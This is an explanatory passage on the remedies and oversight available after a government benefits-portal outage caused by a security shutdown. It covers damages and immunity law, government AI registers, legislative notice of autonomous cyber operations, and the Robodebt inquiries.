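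Judicial review is normally a last resort. The court asks whether a decision was lawful, not whether it was the best one, and the time limit for applying is short. She should challenge the refusal to accept her claim rather than the shutdown itself. If the agency applied the deadline without considering that it had itself closed the portal, the court could cancel the refusal and make the agency decide again. She might then get her €700, but probably not the €200.

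### Claiming damages

To get damages for the €200, she would generally have to prove that the agency breached a legal duty it owed her and that the breach caused her loss. Courts in many countries are reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses when officials are careless.

The investigation's findings help her show causation. If the centre had checked the alert immediately, the portal would have reopened at about 9:45, before her first attempt. She could therefore argue that the failure to check the alert afterwards stopped her from filing, even if a court thought it reasonable to isolate the server. A person whose only attempt was at 9:20 couldn't use that argument.

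EU law can require a state to compensate people for its own serious breach of EU rules if the breach directly causes them a loss, but only if those rules give rights to individuals. NIS2 mostly sets duties for organisations, so it probably won't support her claim.

The GDPR may be more useful. Article 32 requires organisations to be able to restore access to personal data promptly after a technical incident, and Article 82 lets people claim for losses caused by a breach of the regulation. In 2023, in a case about data stolen from Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that the organisation has to prove its security measures were appropriate, so she could make the agency justify the six hours. She would still have to show that she lost money because she couldn't reach her personal data, and this argument is untested for an outage like the portal's.

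Some legal systems compensate people without proof of fault. French administrative law does so when a lawful public measure causes a loss that is unusually serious and specific to a few people. A €200 loss in an outage that affected 40,000 people probably wouldn't qualify.

Few people will hire a lawyer over €200. An agency that wants to put things right could, without admitting liability, offer a fixed payment to anyone who shows a bank charge or late fee from that week.

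### Immunity and secrecy

If she instead sued the state that lent the analyst, state immunity would probably end the case in the host's courts, because approving the shutdown was an official act. This immunity can bar even claims over war crimes. In 2012 the International Court of Justice held that Italy had violated Germany's immunity by letting its courts hear claims by victims of the Nazis. A 2004 UN convention makes an exception for some deaths, injuries and damage to tangible property, but that exception doesn't cover a late benefit payment.

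If a US federal agency had caused the outage, the claimant would face a different obstacle. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the government for some harm from its employees' negligence. Its discretionary-function exception bars claims over policy choices, even when an official abused their discretion. Under the Supreme Court's decisions in *Berkovitz* (1988) and *Gaubert* (1991), a court asks:

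1. *Did the official have a choice?* If a binding rule required the analyst to call the service owner and the analyst didn't, the exception doesn't apply.
2. *Was it the kind of choice that can involve policy?* Deciding how much outage to risk in order to stop an attack probably is. It doesn't matter whether the official actually considered that question.

The argument for the exception is that judges shouldn't use damages claims to remake government policy. But the exception protects an official who never thought about claimants just as much as one who weighed their interests carefully. It also gives agencies a reason to keep their procedures vague, since a claimant can use a binding rule against them. For example, a rule that analysts must call the service owner before isolating a server helps the analysts but creates a legal risk for the agency.

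Combatant immunity, which protects soldiers from prosecution for lawful acts in a war between states, has little to do with the portal. Other rules limit claims for compensation. The US Federal Tort Claims Act excludes claims that arise from the armed forces' combatant activities in wartime, and British courts recognise a "combat immunity" from negligence claims. In *Smith* (2013), the UK Supreme Court refused to extend this immunity automatically to earlier decisions about equipment and training, and let families of soldiers killed in Iraq pursue their claims. By the same reasoning, it might not protect an official who chose an AI tool's threshold in an office months before a battle.

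Secrecy can stop a claimant from finding out whether she has a case. In Britain, the national security exemption in data protection law can remove people's rights over their data, the duty to tell them about a breach, and some powers of the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), according to the ICO's *National security exemption*. The ICO's *Exemptions* adds that organisations can't apply the exemption wholesale and should be able to show, case by case, a real possibility of harm to national security. A minister can certify that the exemption is necessary, and people directly affected can challenge the certificate before a tribunal.

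These barriers mostly affect compensation. The claimant can recover the lost month's entitlement without the analyst's messages, the detection threshold or a ruling against a foreign state. Governments with good reasons for secrecy therefore have more reason to restore entitlements quickly.

### What each oversight body can compel

Claimants can obtain remedies for themselves, but they can rarely make an agency explain how it runs its security operations centre. Other bodies have more power to do that, although the details vary by country.

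| Who asks | What they can usually compel | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Minister | Reports and answers from the agency's head | Allies and vendors owe answers only under agreements or contracts |
| Parliamentary committee | Witnesses and documents | Governments may withhold secrets, and the committee may be reluctant to force a confrontation |
| Auditor | Access to public bodies' records and explanations | Can't order a change |
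| Inspector general | The agency's own records, and documents from outsiders by subpoena | Can only recommend |
| Data protection regulator | Information, access to premises and changes in how a body handles data | National security exemptions |
| Cyber regulator | Evidence of security measures, audits and corrections | Under NIS2, no power over bodies that the directive excludes |
| Ombudsman | Files and answers about a complaint | Usually can't impose a remedy |
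| Court | Evidence from the parties and compliance with its orders | Needs a valid legal claim, and may lack jurisdiction over an ally |

In the portal case, the agency may have to answer questions from the data protection regulator as well as the cyber regulator, because European authorities treat a temporary loss of access to personal data as a possible data breach. It should give both regulators the same timeline of the six hours.

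Auditors are most effective when a parliament uses their work. In January 2025, the Public Accounts Committee (2025) questioned two permanent secretaries and the government's chief technology officer about the National Audit Office's report on AI in government. The auditors had already gathered the evidence, so MPs could spend the hearing asking officials to justify what it showed.

Inspectors general, who investigate US agencies from within, depend on presidents respecting their independence. President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025 without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. That September, a judge ruled that dismissing eight who had sued was unlawful, but didn't reinstate them.

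### Finding out which AI systems government uses

A committee can't ask useful questions about an AI tool if it doesn't know the tool exists. In February 2026, an MP asked whether Britain had or planned a government-wide register of AI systems. The minister, Ian Murray, pointed to a transparency standard for certain algorithms (Parallel Parliament, *Government Departments*, 2026).

MPs can also ask departments one at a time. On 18 November, the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked whether the DWP used any open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) from a developer based in China. Lilian Greenwood replied that the department used none. UK Parliament published her answer on 26 November, the day the department detected the attack that led to its shutdown. Her answer covers a single department and doesn't mention models inside suppliers' products, which would matter for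 a security tool. To learn the same about the whole government, an MP would have to ask every department or find a minister who held the combined information.

The lack of a full list could also slow the response to an incident. In October, Narayan told the Commons that the government would set up a specialist capability to respond to major incidents involving agentic AI (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). If a widely used model failed, responders would first have to find out which departments relied on it.

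Even a direct request may not get an answer. The Science and Technology Committee's *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026) reports that the government declined to identify the public bodies that hadn't yet adopted basic data practices.

### The British algorithm register and its exemptions

The standard that Murray mentioned is the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), under which public bodies publish a record of each relevant tool. It is mandatory for central government departments and for agencies that serve or regularly deal with the public. Data in government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) explains that each organisation identifies its own tools. The government has also added compliance to its digital spending controls, according to PublicTechnology's *Algorithmic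 transparency requirement added to digital spend controls* (2025). Officials who approve budgets can therefore ask for a missing record.

The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) requires a record for a tool that deals directly with the public or significantly influences decisions with a "public effect". Scoring and triage tools can qualify even if a person makes the final decision. The requirement applies from the pilot stage.

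The policy doesn't make clear whether a tool that recommends isolating a server would need a record. Isolating a server could close a benefits portal, which would have a material effect on people. But the policy's stated scope is operational decisions about individuals, organisations or groups, so a department could argue that a decision about a server doesn't count. None of the policy's examples is a cyber security tool.

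A tool that qualifies may still be exempt. Officials imagine that somebody has requested the full record under the Freedom of Information Act, then do one of the following:

- publish everything, if they would release everything
- remove details or describe them more generally, if they would withhold those details
- publish no record at all, if they would refuse to confirm or deny that the tool exists

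According to the policy, the last case should be rare. A department could usually describe a containment tool and its purpose without revealing the threshold. But the mandatory standard does not cover organisations outside the Freedom of Information Act, including the intelligence agency GCHQ and therefore the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of it.

If the published register has no record of a tool, the public can't tell whether the tool is secret, isn't covered by the rules, was forgotten or doesn't exist. Giving the National Audit Office access to a complete confidential list would let someone outside the department check which of these is true. The register could also include the number of tools each department left out on security grounds, unless that number is itself sensitive.

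Australia makes it easier to see which agencies haven't reported. Its agencies must publish statements about their use of AI, though these don't have to describe every tool. ANU Cybernetics' *How the Australian Government talks about its use of AI* tracks 126 agencies, of which 112 have published statements, 11 are exempt and three haven't published yet.

AI inventories also often miss contractors. New York's state inventory left out the Office of Children and Family Services, although the office had publicised a subcontractor's use of AI to monitor and train caseworkers, according to Route Fifty's *New York Is struggling to track its own AI use* (2026). A register of security tools would have the same gap if it left out the companies that run security operations centres.

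### Deeks on cyber autonomy and legislatures

Registers describe tools that governments already use. *Will Cyber Autonomy Undercut Democratic Accountability?* (Deeks, 2020) is concerned with decisions that could lead to war before a legislature hears about them.

Legislatures already struggle to oversee military cyber operations, because these are small, secret and hard to notice. A large troop deployment needs money and public support, which gives legislators a chance to object. Many constitutions also let the executive respond to a sudden attack without first asking the legislature. Deeks argues that autonomy makes oversight even harder. If software detects an attack and strikes back at machine speed, it could create a crisis with another state before legislators, or even most ministers, know anything has happened.

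Autonomy may also shift power within the executive. Foreign, justice and intelligence officials can argue with the defence ministry during a slower crisis, but when software acts within seconds, they can only influence its rules beforehand. Deeks therefore wants civilian officials and lawyers from several agencies to help write those rules. She also recommends that legislatures gain more technical expertise and consider laws that limit how governments develop and use autonomous cyber tools.

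The argument is strongest for software that can act on another country's systems, since isolating a domestic server is very unlikely to start a war. Autonomy might also give legislators a better opportunity to intervene, because someone has to write the rules in advance and a committee can read them. But that only helps if the committee knows the rules exist and has staff who understand them.

### Notifying legislatures within 72 hours

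In October 2026, Malik and colleagues proposed a 72-hour notice meant to guarantee that a committee knows when its government authorises an autonomous offensive system. The notice would confirm that officials had reviewed the deployment and assessed its proportionality. It would also describe the targets and foreseeable side effects, but would not include the underlying intelligence.

A government could satisfy this duty with an empty summary, so the proposal lets the committee hold a closed session to question the technical staff who carried out the review. Malik and colleagues argue that a false account is harder to keep up under repeated questioning than to write in a summary. That is plausible, but they acknowledge that they know of no direct test of it in secret oversight.

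Existing law is a bigger obstacle. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee can examine a particular operation only if both it and the prime minister agree that the operation is over, with limited exceptions, so the head of the government under scrutiny can keep the committee out. The French law withholds the instructions that authorise a current operation, and those are what the notice would report. Malik and colleagues prefer the Canadian approach, which lets a minister block a review of an ongoing activity if the review would harm national security. The minister must give reasons, and the block ends when the activity does. They would add a duty to notify the committee at the start.

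The paper is less reliable on the United States. It concludes that Congress never sees a record of each cyber deployment, because certain military raids must be reported within 48 hours while cyber operations are covered in quarterly briefings. But section 395 of the same part of US law already requires written notice within 48 hours of a "sensitive military cyber operation". The proposal would still add to this requirement, which doesn't cover every operation and sets a deadline that starts after the operation rather than at its authorisation.

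Secrecy limits what a notice can achieve. Malik and colleagues answer the worry about leaks by pointing out that committees already handle classified material and that the notice contains only conclusions. But a committee that sees only conclusions depends on the government's description of its own conduct. Members who can't tell the public what they know also have few ways to put pressure on a minister.

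Speed is the harder problem, because an autonomous operation could be over within minutes, long before a notice is due. A single authorisation might also last a year and cover hundreds of actions, so the committee would receive one notice before most of them happened. The law should require another notice whenever the targets or the model change, and a report on what the system did. Notification can preserve a record outside the executive, and officials who expect questions may be more careful when they sign, but it still can't stop an operation that has already finished.

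Malik and colleagues also point out that if the duty applied only after the government had made an internal finding about command responsibility, officials could evade it by not making the finding. Their proposal attaches the duty to the authorisation itself, which is better drafting.

### Robodebt and its consequences

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how long it can take to hold individual officials to account. It was an automated system for recovering welfare payments, not a cyber operation, and its central calculation was simple arithmetic. From 2015, the government spread people's annual income evenly over the year and compared the result with what they had reported each fortnight. If someone earned A$26,000 in half a year, then spent the other half on benefits and correctly reported no income, averaging made it look as though they had hidden A$1,000 for each fortnight on benefits.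 The government then demanded repayment unless the person could prove the figure wrong.

In November 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt calculated this way was unlawful. In 2020 it began refunding more than A$700 million and agreed to pay A$112 million to settle a class action. It agreed to pay another A$475 million in September 2025, after a royal commission had uncovered more evidence of what officials knew. The refunds began well before anyone had established individual fault.

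The royal commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, reported in July 2023. A sealed chapter recommended investigations by bodies including the federal police, the anti-corruption commission and the public service regulator. All these investigations have finished, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed*.

The public service regulator found in 2024 that 12 officials had broken the code of conduct 97 times. Some had already left the service and could no longer be demoted or fined. The anti-corruption commission had declined to investigate the six people referred to it, but reversed that decision after its inspector criticised how the commission's head had handled a conflict of interest.

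On 11 March 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) published its findings on former prime minister Scott Morrison and five former or serving officials. It found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct (NACC, 2026). *Monthly update March 2026* (NACC, 2026) reports that investigators heard from more than 40 witnesses and found no corrupt conduct, as the law defines it, by the other four.

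Kate Chaney's *NACC’s report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026) reports that Mark Withnell intentionally misled officials in another department who were preparing a cabinet submission in 2015, and that Serena Wilson intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman during an investigation in 2017. The ombudsman had the power to question officials two years before the government conceded in court, but depended on them to answer honestly.

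The Robodebt inquiry found two people corrupt, but the commission won't refer either of them for prosecution, according to ACOSS (2026), which represents Australian welfare organisations. SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reports that the commission also made no recommendations. Chaney, an independent MP, called for stronger regulation of automated decisions in government.

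A corruption inquiry into the portal outage would probably find no corruption, because the evidence so far shows only carelessness. That could change if the contributing state's blacked-out messages contain an order to isolate the server. Someone may then have misled the investigators about the order, which would be more serious than what the analyst did in those 90 seconds.
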